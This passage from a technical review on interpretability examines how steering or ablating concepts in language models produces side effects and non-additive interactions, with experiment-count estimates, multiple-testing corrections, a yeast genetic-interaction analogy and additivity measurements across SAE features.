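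These correlations correspond to 42% and 18% of the variance. They are not directly comparable with the figures from the 67 behaviours, which come from predictions for behaviours left out of the fit. The space also reflects the model's ratings, whereas Ong and colleagues compared steering directions. Distance is symmetric too, so it also can't predict when two concepts affect each other with opposite signs.

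*PERSONA* (2026) describes one pair of personality traits that behaved as their similarity would suggest. The directions for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, and steering toward nervousness increased carelessness 18% as much as it increased nervousness. Such cases make it reasonable to expect side effects between similar concepts, but they don't show that dissimilar concepts have none.

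Even the cosine depends on the layer at which researchers measure it. *ORBIT* (2026) compared directions for different tones of voice and found that the same pair could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Ong and colleagues steered each model at one layer, so their matrix describes the effects of steering at that layer.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered runs

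Ong and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a forecast that treats the steered and the measured behaviour differently. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran the model without steering on the six kinds of prompt, which gave 1,288 to 2,039 texts per model. They recorded the activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five layers later, and had the judge score every text.
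2. For each behaviour B, they trained a linear probe r at the later layer to predict the judge's score from the activations.
3. They fitted a matrix W, the propagation map, that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the steering layer.
4. To forecast the effect of steering A, they multiplied A's direction v by W, which estimates how the added vector will look at the later layer. They then took the dot product with B's probe:

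predicted effect of A on B = (W v_A) · r_B.

This allows the two effects to have opposite signs. For example, suppose the directions are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and W maps (x, y) to (x, 0.5x + y). At the later layer, v_A becomes (1, 0.5) and v_B stays (0, 1). If the probes are r_A = (1, −0.3) and r_B = (0, 1), the predicted effect of steering A on B is +0.5, and that of steering B on A is −0.3. The cosine between v_A and v_B is zero, so a prediction based on it would have been no effect either way.

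The researchers tested the forecast on steering directions whose measured effects they had set aside. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for these directions. It covers only the 37 to 46 measured behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
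| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar measured row | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The map improves on cosine but remains far below the limit. Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Steering the model and applying the probes to the real activations gave correlations of only 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34.

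The forecast also has a setting that controls how strongly the fitting procedure simplifies W, and the researchers chose it using the measured effects of the other behaviours. With a fixed setting, which is closer to what someone with no matrix could do, the correlations were 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35.

Copying a row works better than forecasting one, but it requires an already measured matrix. The method chooses which row to copy by cosine similarity, so its results imply that similar directions often have similar effects on other behaviours. The cosine between two directions still poorly predicts how they affect each other.

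The headline figure of 68 to 78% is how often the measured score moved in the direction the forecast predicted. Ong and colleagues checked this on the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects. The forecast was right for 68%, 78% and 71% of them, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

Despite that figure, the forecast missed most of the largest side effects. The flagged tenth contained only 18 to 23% of them, although the predicted sign was right for at least 90% of those it did contain. Cosine was nearly as good at predicting signs, with 66%, 75% and 67% correct among its own strongest predictions, and the difference could be due to chance. The map's clearer advantages are that it ranks effects better and covers behaviours without a working steering direction.

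The size of an effect depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which is steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 34 to 49% of the variance in effect size, and the steered behaviour alone explained 5 to 15%. Some behaviours change no matter which behaviour is steered. A list of these sensitive behaviours was more useful than the forecast for finding the largest side effects of a new direction.

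### How far the results depend on the method and the judge

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, found a similar difference in sensitivity with other readouts. They steered five targets, which were refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias, and measured the effects on 18 existing datasets. They summarise the side effects, which they call entanglement, as a root mean square:

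entanglement = √(average of the squared score changes on all datasets outside the target).

Changes of +10, −10 and 0 percentage points have a root mean square of √(200/3), or about 8 points. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling, but it also discards the sign.

Social behaviours such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgement, changed most regardless of which behaviour the researchers steered. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% in the other two models, but it stayed below 2% on reasoning tests. Some individual effects were much larger, with social behaviours deteriorating by up to 76%. Removing refusal lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%, and steering against hallucination shifted political answers as far as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

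Siu and colleagues also compared five steering methods, whereas Ong and colleagues built all their directions in one way. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods were aimed at the same kind of hallucination, inventing unsupported facts, but one reduced another kind, contradicting the supplied text, while the other increased it. An entry in a cross-effect matrix is therefore specific to the steering method as well as the pair of behaviours.

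The scores in Ong's matrix are also uncertain. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the texts both had scored, but agreement with a human was weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 texts for each of 15 behaviours by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. The correlation between these ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and reached the required 0.70 for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and using analogies. The two judges may share errors that a person would notice.

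Behaviours in a text are also only indirect evidence of features inside the model. Steering toward policy explanations may raise initiative because one internal concept strengthens another, or because longer explanations leave more room for suggestions. The matrix can't show which. Some behaviours are near opposites by definition. Answers score higher for minimality if they stay within the question and higher for initiative if they go beyond it, so the effect of −0.90 between the two is unsurprising. Ong and colleagues checked for this problem and found that behaviours that exclude each other in ordinary text were no more common among the significant pairs than among all pairs.

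Finally, they steered each direction alone, so the results show how minimal answers and initiative each affect refusal, but not whether the two effects add when both directions are active. Testing all 2,211 pairs of the 67 behaviours in the same way would require more than four million further texts per model.

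## Counting the experiments: which costs grow in proportion and which explode

The number of experiments a map needs depends on whether it records cross-effects or interactions. Ong and colleagues filled a matrix of thousands of cross-effects by steering 67 behaviours one at a time. A map of interactions also needs experiments that change several concepts together, and the number of these experiments grows much faster than the number of concepts.

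### One intervention per concept

Suppose a researcher wants to know how each of N concepts affects every other. A table of these effects has N(N − 1) entries, but she needs only N interventions and one unsteered run for comparison, because she can read all the other concepts while steering one. Going from ten concepts to twenty raises the number of interventions from 10 to 20 and the number of entries from 90 to 380.

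Reading the texts can still take a lot of compute if a judge model does it, because the judge needs a separate pass for each behaviour in each text. For each steered model, Ong and colleagues had 128,640 texts scored on 67 behaviours, which took 8.6 million passes. Scoring took about 18 GPU-hours for each of the six kinds of prompt, compared with 12 to 17 for writing the texts. Doubling the number of behaviours would double both the number of texts and the scores per text, so the judge would need four times as many passes.

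### Pairs, triples and all subsets

Each pair needs one joint intervention, and the order of the two concepts doesn't matter, so N concepts require N(N − 1)/2. For groups of k concepts the number is "N choose k":

N! / (k! (N − k)!), which for triples is N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6.

An interaction of three concepts is what remains after subtracting the single effects and the pair interactions. Written out in effects, it is

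interaction(A, B, C) = effect(A, B and C) − effect(A and B) − effect(A and C) − effect(B and C) + effect(A) + effect(B) + effect(C).

So a map of triples also requires all the pairs and all the single interventions.

To measure interactions of every order among N concepts, the researcher has to test every subset of them. She can either change each concept or leave it alone, so there are 2ᴺ subsets, including the one with no change. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) applies the same count to the words of a prompt. The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" has six words, so there are 64 possible choices of which words to mask. A method that scores words separately credits "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment but misses the double negative. Existing methods for finding such interactions handle only about 20 inputs, which already have more than a million subsets.

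| Interventions needed | 10 concepts | 20 concepts | 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concepts | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Pairs | 45 | 190 | 780 |
| Triples | 120 | 1,140 | 9,880 |
| All subsets | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10¹² |

Doubling the number of concepts roughly quadruples the pairs and multiplies the triples by eight or more, but it squares the number of subsets. The number of experiments therefore depends heavily on how large a group of concepts the map has to cover. Ma and colleagues found that adding pair terms to predictions based on single effects improved the ranking of unseen feature combinations in all 18 settings they tested. When they steered a model on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions, their measure of agreement between the predicted and measured rankings rose from 0.59 to 0.78. This is good evidence that pairs are worth measuring, but it doesn't show that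 pairs are enough, since triples, larger groups or noise could account for the remaining error.

### Prompts, doses, samples and layers

Each combination of concepts has to be tested under several conditions, so

runs = combinations × prompts × doses × samples × layers.

For Ong and colleagues, this came to 96 × 5 × 4 × 1 = 1,920 texts per steered behaviour. Doubling the number of prompts or samples doubles the number of texts, whether the map covers single concepts or triples. Adding doses or layers has a greater effect when the map covers larger groups of concepts. With five doses of each concept, a pair has 25 combinations of doses and a triple has 125. If the researcher can steer each concept at any of ten layers, a pair has 100 combinations of layers.

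A map that distinguishes between contexts also needs enough prompts in each. Ong and colleagues calculated separate effects for their six kinds of prompt in Gemma-3-4B and subtracted each pair's average effect, to see what was specific to the context. When they compared two halves of the data, these remainders had a correlation of only 0.28. With 16 prompts of each kind, each half would have held eight. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliability rises with the number of measurements:

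new reliability = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where r is the old reliability and m is the factor by which the data grow. To raise 0.28 to 0.8, m must be about 10, which means roughly 80 prompts of each kind. A dependable map by context would therefore cost about five times as much as the pooled one.

### Three sizes of map

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 33,554,432 features, usually rounded to 34 million. Ameisen and colleagues later trained a dictionary of similar size on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table compares the 34-million-feature Sonnet dictionary with two smaller sets of concepts.

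| Interventions needed | 16 features | 67 behaviours | 33,554,432 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concepts | 16 | 67 | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
| Pairs | 120 | 2,211 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Triples | 560 | 47,905 | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| All subsets | 65,536 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | a number with 10 million digits |

If one GPU completes ten runs a second, a researcher can test all 65,536 subsets of 16 features on one prompt in under two hours. Testing every subset takes 29 hours with 20 features and 78 days with 26.

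Testing the pairs of the 67 behaviours would require 4.2 million texts and 5,900 to 6,900 GPU-hours, including scoring, at the rates Ong and colleagues report. The triples would require about 92 million texts and 129,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, or about six days on a thousand GPUs. A large company could afford this, but few academic groups could.

These figures assume that the doses of the combined behaviours rise and fall together, so they don't cover raising one behaviour while lowering another. A full grid has 25 combinations of doses per pair. Nine of them have at least one behaviour at its natural level and are already in the single-concept data, which leaves 16 new combinations. The pairs alone would then need 13.6 million texts. The Gemma models would need fewer, because only 52 of the 67 behaviours had a working steering direction in each model. Those 52 form 1,326 pairs, which would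 take 2.5 million texts at 1,920 per pair if the doses move together.

For the large dictionary, even the pairs are too many to test. At a million runs a second, with one prompt, one dose and no repeats, the single interventions would take 34 seconds, the pairs 18 years and the triples 200 million years. That speed is unrealistic. In the study of 67 behaviours, each GPU generated one text every two or three seconds, so generating a million texts a second would take two to three million GPUs. A readout that needs only a single pass through the model would take much less compute, but repeated tests of every pair would still be impractical.

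The count includes features that are almost never active. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Without them, 11.7 million features remain, and testing their pairs would take a little over two years at the same speed. The count also depends on which dictionary the researchers choose. The smallest of the three had 1,048,576 features, of which about 2% were inactive in the sample, and testing its pairs would take six days. But its map would take less time partly because it would leave out many rarer concepts, for which a smaller dictionary has no separate features.

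### One prompt or all contexts

A map for one prompt is much smaller, because only a small fraction of the features are active on any token and the researcher can skip ablating the rest. In all three Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models choose the language they answer in, reports similar numbers for open SAEs, with hundreds of features active out of tens or hundreds of thousands.

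If 100 features are active, testing them singly and in pairs takes 5,051 runs, made up of 100 single ablations, 4,950 pair ablations and one unaltered run. At ten runs a second, this takes about eight minutes. Ablating all 161,700 triples takes another four and a half hours. Testing every subset is impossible, since there are about 10³⁰ of them.

That count covers one token at one layer. A 20-token prompt with 100 active features per token has 2,000 combinations of feature and position, which form about two million pairs. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) note in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* that a single sentence can activate thousands of features. The researcher can limit the count by studying only the last token, or by treating a feature as one unit wherever it appears in the prompt.

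The saving applies only to ablation. Steering can add a feature that is inactive on the prompt, so a complete map of steering effects for one prompt would still include every feature in the dictionary.

Other prompts activate other features, so a map over all contexts has to cover far more pairs. Suppose 300 features are active on each of 10 million tokens. Each token has 44,850 pairs, so at most 4.5 × 10¹¹ different pairs can occur together on a token in the whole sample, which is less than 0.1% of the dictionary's pairs. Testing that many pairs would still take a hundred GPUs 14 years at ten runs a second each. Even then, each pair would be tested in only one context, and the interaction may be different in another.

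Researchers can also restrict the map to one subject. Winnicki and colleagues built a graph for a biology textbook, using textbooks on world history and geology for comparison. They kept features that were clearly present in the biology text, more characteristic of it than of the other books, or concentrated in particular chapters. They then checked each candidate against example sentences and used the remaining features to build one graph for the whole book and separate graphs for single sentences. Their graphs come from activations and weights rather than interventions, but the same restriction would reduce the number of causal tests needed. A subject with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, and a single GPU could test each pair once in 14 hours. The map would cover only that subject and would miss any influence from the removed features, such as those for tone or formatting.

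### False positives

Researchers usually call an effect significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. If none of the effects is real, the expected number of false positives is

number of tests × 0.05.

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests, which produce about three false positives. At the same rate, the 3,432 entries that Ong and colleagues tested in Gemma-3-4B would produce about 172. A map of pairs would have many more entries, because each joint run also measures how the pair affects every other behaviour. With 2,211 pairs and 65 other behaviours for each, the map would have 143,715 interactions and about 7,200 false positives.

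Two corrections are common. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Ong and colleagues used, instead limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one in position i with 0.05 × i / (number of tests). They find the last p-value at or below its limit, then accept that result and all results with smaller p-values.

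Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, so only the first is significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. Ong and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg to accept 1,124 entries in Gemma-3-4B, and they should expect at most about 56 of these to be false.

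*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies another method, called knockoffs, to SAE features. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, with the same statistical relations to the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. It accepts a feature only if that feature predicts the outcome sufficiently better than its copy. It selected 129 features with a false discovery rate of at most 10%, so about 13 of them may be false. This limit holds on average over repeated studies, and the share in any one study can be higher. The test measures association with labelled data, so passing it does not show that a feature has a causal effect.

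Statisticians still consider the problem open for interpretability. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing methods among the contributions statistics could make when researchers screen thousands of neurons. It also warns that many current findings come from small sets of examples, which makes it easy to select favourable ones.

### Samples for small effects

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many samples. The smallest change that Ong and colleagues could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on their scale. To detect changes of 0.05 to 0.06, they would need about 384 prompts instead of 96, which comes to about 515,000 texts per model.

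Interactions are harder to measure than single effects. A single effect is the difference between two average scores, one with the intervention and one without. A pair interaction combines four averages, one each for intervening on A alone, B alone, both and neither. If each average has an independent error with variance σ²/n, where n is the number of samples, the variance is 2σ²/n for a single effect and 4σ²/n for a pair interaction. The pair interaction therefore needs twice as many samples per condition for the same precision. A triple interaction combines eight averages and needs four times as many as a single effect. If a pair interaction is also half as large as the single effects, detecting it takes eight times as many samples per condition as detecting a single effect. Using the same prompts in every condition reduces the error, but the interaction still has more sources of noise.

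Correcting for many tests raises the number of samples each test needs, but this number grows much more slowly than the number of tests. For an 80% chance of detecting a given effect with normally distributed errors, the Bonferroni correction for 3,432 tests requires about 3.4 times as many samples per test as a single uncorrected test. Correcting for all 5.6 × 10¹⁴ pairs in the large dictionary requires about 11 times as many. The number of pairs is therefore a bigger obstacle for the large dictionary than the stricter threshold.

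### A complete screen of pairs in yeast

Geneticists have screened nearly all pairs of the roughly 6,000 genes in baker's yeast. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues used automated breeding to create more than 23 million double mutants, each with changes in two genes, and measured how well they grew. Two genes interact if the double mutant grows better or worse than expected from the two single mutants. In the extreme case, the yeast survives the loss of either gene but dies if it loses both.

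The screen covered 5,416 genes, which form 14.7 million distinct pairs. There were more double mutants than pairs partly because the researchers used several altered versions of some genes. Yeast can't live without its essential genes, so the researchers weakened these instead of deleting them, much as language model researchers steer a concept by a moderate amount instead of removing it.

About 550,000 interactions were negative, meaning the double mutant grew worse than expected, and about 350,000 were positive. The average gene interacted negatively with about 2% of the genes tested and positively with about 1%. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as the others. The most connected tenth of genes had 3.5 times as many as the average gene.

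A p-value below 0.05 would not have been enough to identify interactions at this scale. Among 23 million double mutants with no real interactions, about 1.15 million would fall below that threshold, more than the total number of interactions the researchers reported. Costanzo and colleagues' supplement gives three thresholds, and the intermediate one also requires a minimum interaction size. The researchers estimated error rates by repeating 40 of the screens five times each and treating an interaction as real if it appeared at least twice.

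The yeast screen shows that a complete map of pairs is possible for several thousand units. But the screen had one main readout, growth, under a limited set of conditions, whereas a language model has many readouts and an open-ended range of prompts. The large Claude dictionary has about 24 million times as many pairs as the screen had double mutants. Nobody knows whether SAE features interact as rarely as yeast genes do. If 3% of that dictionary's pairs interacted, a complete map would contain 17 trillion interactions.

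## When the effects of two concepts do not add

If the effects of concepts always added, a researcher could predict the effect of any joint intervention from the effects of single ones, without testing pairs. Much of a transformer's computation is additive. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and an SAE's decoder also sums its features. Interactions arise when later layers apply non-linear functions to the residual stream.

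### Where interactions come from

Normalisation is one reason the effects of two concepts do not add. Before a layer reads the residual stream, it divides the vector by a quantity proportional to its length. Suppose concept A is the first entry of the vector (2, 2, 1) and concept B is the second. The length is 3, so the layer reads A as 2/3, or 0.67. Without B, the vector is (2, 0, 1), its length is 2.24, and the layer reads A as 0.89. Removing B raises the reading of A by about a third, although the two directions are perpendicular. If A has already been removed, its reading stays at zero when B is removed, so the effect of removing B depends on whether A is present.

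Attention is another source of non-additive effects. It gives each earlier token a score, then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the total of the exponentials so that the weights sum to one. If 100 tokens all score 0, each has a weight of 0.01. If A and B each add 3 to the score of one token, its weight is 0.80 with both concepts, 0.17 with one and 0.01 with neither. Removing one concept lowers the weight by 0.63, and removing both lowers it by 0.79, far less than 1.27, the sum of the two separate reductions.

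If A and B each add 6 instead, the weight is almost 1 with both concepts and still 0.80 with either one alone. Removing one lowers the weight by only 0.20, but removing both lowers it by 0.99, more than twice the sum of the single losses. Doubling the contributions has changed the sign of the interaction in this example. The weight can't exceed 1, so the second concept has little left to add. This saturation also occurs in output probabilities and in any unit whose response levels off.

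Many current models also use gating, in which an MLP multiplies pairs of numbers so that one controls how much of the other passes through. If A sets the gate to 2 and B sets the value to 3, the output is 6. Removing either A or B lowers the output by 6, to zero, and removing both lowers it by the same amount.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive a formula that covers all smooth operations of this kind. They apply it to one component and the rest of the stream, but the algebra is the same for any two changes u and v at one point in the model:

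interaction = uᵀ H̄ v, with |interaction| ≤ ‖u‖ × ‖v‖ × greatest curvature.

The interaction is the change in the score when both interventions are made together, minus the changes each produces alone. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, which measure its curvature, averaged over the region the two interventions span. If the curvature stays about the same, halving the strength of both interventions cuts the interaction to a quarter, while the single effects fall by about half. Weaker interventions should therefore look more additive than strong ones. Ma and colleagues found this in eight of nine settings when they removed half of each feature's contribution instead of all of it.

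### OR and AND

Two extreme cases show what a map of single effects can miss. For convenience, we count each effect as a loss, which is the intact score minus the score after the removal. This reverses the sign of interactions calculated from changes in score, so an interaction of −6 becomes +6.

The table covers the three cases from the first section, in which either concept is enough (OR), both are necessary (AND), or each contributes independently. The intact score is 2 in the independent case and 1 in the other two. The last column shows the result of adding one concept to a run with neither.

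| Case | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction | Gain from adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

A map of single ablations would contain only zeros for OR. For AND, it would contain two effects of 1, which correctly show that both concepts matter but are the same as the entries for two independent concepts. Adding them would predict a loss of 2 from removing both concepts, when the true loss is 1.

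A map made by adding absent concepts has the opposite weakness. It detects both concepts in the OR case but neither in the AND case. Researchers who can run both kinds of test can distinguish all three cases without a joint intervention, at least in examples as clean as these.

Real components fall between the extremes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues gave GPT-2 sentences about an event that lasted from one year to another, where the second year has to be later. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score for valid years by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction was therefore 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = +0.216. The two MLPs overlap in function, and adding their separate effects underestimates their joint effect by about a fifth. MLP 0, the first in the model, had negative interactions with each of the next three, between −0.286 and −0.391, as one would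 expect if those three use its output and so contribute less once it is ablated.

### Terms of every order

With three or more concepts, interactions can involve the whole group. The Möbius transform splits the loss from a joint removal into one term for each subset of the removed concepts. Let L(S) be the loss when researchers remove all the concepts in a set S, and |S| the number of concepts in it. The term for S is

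m(S) = sum over all subsets R of S of (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × L(R).

The loss from removing S itself has a plus sign, sets with one concept fewer have a minus sign, and the signs continue to alternate. For a single concept, the term is just its effect. For a pair it is the interaction in the table above. The joint loss is the sum of all the terms:

L(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of m(T).

This works because the loss from every smaller set is added to the total as often as it is subtracted, so it cancels. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove an equivalent expansion for patching several components at once.

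The losses in the following example are invented.

| Concepts removed | Loss | Term |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 − 1 − 2 = +1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 − 2 − 0 = 0 |
| A, B and C | 7 | 7 − 4 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = +3 |

Removing C alone has no effect, and removing it along with either A or B adds nothing to the loss. A map of single and pairwise effects would therefore omit C and predict a loss of 4 from removing all three concepts, when the true loss is 7. The interaction between A and B is +1 while C is present but 7 − 1 − 2 + 0 = +4 once C is removed, so a single number for a pair is valid only for one state of the other concepts.

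If any one of three concepts is enough to produce a score, the single and pair terms are all zero and the triple term is +1. In general, when a model has n interchangeable ways to produce a result, only the term of order n is nonzero. The triple term is also +1 when all three concepts are necessary, but the single terms are then +1 and the pair terms −1. Distinguishing redundancy from joint necessity therefore requires the lower terms.

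The expansion is exact for any model, but it has 2ᴺ − 1 terms for N concepts, so calculating all of them saves no experiments. The expansion saves work only if most of the higher-order terms are small enough to ignore, and this has to be measured.

### How nearly active features add

Ma and colleagues measured how much of a model's response even the best additive description fails to explain. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token. They removed the contributions of random subsets of these features, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and recorded a score, such as the correct word's lead over a wrong one. They tested 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets.

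They used 256 of the tested subsets to fit the formula

predicted score = constant + one coefficient for each feature that is kept,

and the other 128 to check its predictions. The additivity residual is

residual = mean squared error of the best such formula / variance of the score.

The first-order residual is 0 if the effects add exactly and 1 if the additive formula does no better than always predicting the average. The second-order residual uses a formula that also has a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs of features. Ma and colleagues prove that if every feature has an independent 50% chance of being kept, the first-order residual equals the share of the variance that comes from interactions among two or more features.

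In the AND case, the four subsets score 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a variance of 3/16. The best additive formula predicts 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16, a third of the variance, and the residual is 1/3. The OR case has the same residual. Since even a pure AND or OR of two features leaves a residual of only 1/3, a residual of 0.3 indicates strong interaction.

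The measured residuals were much lower. The main experiments tested three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) on six behaviours, including copying a name, matching a verb to its subject and recalling a fact. Across the 18 pairings of model and behaviour, each with 1,000 prompts, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so additive formulas explained roughly 92 to 98% of the variance for a typical prompt.

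Even when an additive formula fits the joint effects well, single ablations may predict them less well. Each coefficient in the formula reflects a feature's average effect over many combinations of the others, whereas a single ablation measures its effect only when everything else is intact. In the OR case, the average effect is 0.5, but the single-ablation effect is 0. A low residual shows that good additive coefficients exist, but researchers may have to test many subsets to find them.

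#### Features against rotated coordinates

Some of this additivity might come from the small region of activation space that the 16 features occupy, in which case other directions in that region would show it too. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the features' contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures covered the same region and had the same total, so the intact activation and the later layers were unchanged. They used 100 prompts per setting and eight sets of mixtures per prompt, and the SAE features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings.

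The difference varied a lot. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the residual was 0.022 with the features and 0.120 with the mixtures. For comparing numbers in the same model, the residuals were nearly equal, at 0.065 with the features and 0.066 with the mixtures. The results are good evidence that SAE features are better units for an additive map than arbitrary directions. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, so the comparison does not show that SAE features are the best units available.

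#### What pairs contribute

Adding the pair coefficients raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured scores on unseen subsets from 0.9782 to 0.9959. The additive formula already ranked subsets well, so the improvement matters most for finding the best combination rather than a rough ordering. When the researchers used the predictions to choose the highest-scoring subset, the additive formula's choice scored below the best one by 2.7% of the full range. With the pair coefficients, the gap was 0.5%.

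Adding 120 pair terms gives a formula more freedom to fit the data, so Ma and colleagues compared the pair formula with formulas that had 120 randomly chosen triple terms instead. The pair formula ranked unseen subsets better in all 18 settings. The pair terms therefore capture more of the missing structure than an equal number of random triples, although a few of the 560 possible triples could still be important.

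#### Early layers

The effects are nearly additive mainly in late layers. At the earliest layers tested in the three main models, the median residuals ranged from 0.11 to 0.32, and the highest was close to the value for a pure AND or OR. The residual fell from the early layer to the late one in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was copying a name in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26.

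Random mixtures of the features showed the same fall in eight of nine comparisons, so part of the explanation is that fewer non-linear operations remain after a late layer. This creates a trade-off for mapping, because a cross-effect needs later layers in which to develop, and those layers also create interactions.

### Steering directions add less well

Ma and colleagues also tested adding features to the model instead of removing them. They took 16 steering directions, each at a different layer between 12 and 30, that an earlier study had selected to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. They switched on 1,024 combinations of these directions at fixed strengths and measured the model's accuracy with each combination on 1,400 questions.

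The first-order residual was 0.64, many times higher than for the active features at late layers. Adding pair terms lowered it to 0.39 and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. So even a model with all single and pair terms left more than a third of the variation unexplained, possibly in part because the fitted coefficients were imprecise.

The result also varied across subjects, each with 100 questions. Pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law, and lowered it slightly in economics, engineering and mathematics. When data are limited, a fitted pair term can be mostly noise, and including it then makes predictions worse.

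The residual also depended on the number of directions. In a smaller test with 384 combinations, it was 0.26 for six directions, 0.50 for eight, and between 0.58 and 0.81 for ten to twenty. When the directions were active features in a Gemma model and the task was to name the recipient of an object, going from six to twenty directions raised the residual only from 0.055 to 0.069.

| | Removing active features | Adding steering directions |
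|---|---|---|
| Location | one layer, usually late | 16 layers |
| Readout | difference in logits, or one logit | accuracy on 1,400 questions |
| Rank correlation, singles only | 0.9782 | 0.5874 |
| Rank correlation with pairs | 0.9959 | 0.7790 |

Features already active on a prompt thus combine almost additively at late layers, while added steering directions combine much less additively. The whole difference can't be attributed to adding rather than removing, because the two experiments also differ in other ways. Some of the steering directions are added as early as layer 12, so their effects pass through more non-linear operations than those of a change at a late layer. Accuracy changes in steps, when a different answer moves into first place, while logits change smoothly. Steering can also push activations to values the model rarely produces, where its responses may be less linear. A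 fair comparison would use the same layer, readout and prompts for both.

Developers who combine several steering vectors in deployment still have reason to be cautious. Effects are less additive in this situation, so a table of the vectors' separate effects is a poor guide to their combined effect.

### Three features that replace one another

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports an OR-like case among three SAE features in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The texts that activated these features most were about the philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. The features' directions were nearly perpendicular, with pairwise cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24.

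Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered negatively along one or all three of these directions while the model wrote a recipe for tomato soup, explained a car engine or described how to change a tyre. At a dose of about 0.3, subtracting any single feature left these texts intact. Subtracting all three at the same strength produced texts that kept the layout of a recipe but lost much of its content, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". They conclude that the features are individually substitutable but jointly necessary for writing about concrete things, because the model can fill in content from the remaining directions when one is missing, but not when all three are.

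A map of single effects would show no relation between these features and recipes. But a joint intervention also disturbs the model more than a single one. Three perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a sum of length √3, or 1.73, and here the length was 1.91 because the features overlap slightly. To control for this, the researchers doubled the dose of the philosophy feature alone, which moved the activations about as far as all three features had together. They also tried 50 random directions at that larger dose, and five other sets of three features that were active on ordinary prompts, with each set matched to the original in length and overlap. A strict detector counted the texts that contained meaningless placeholders.

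| Intervention | Texts with placeholders |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| One feature at twice the dose | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

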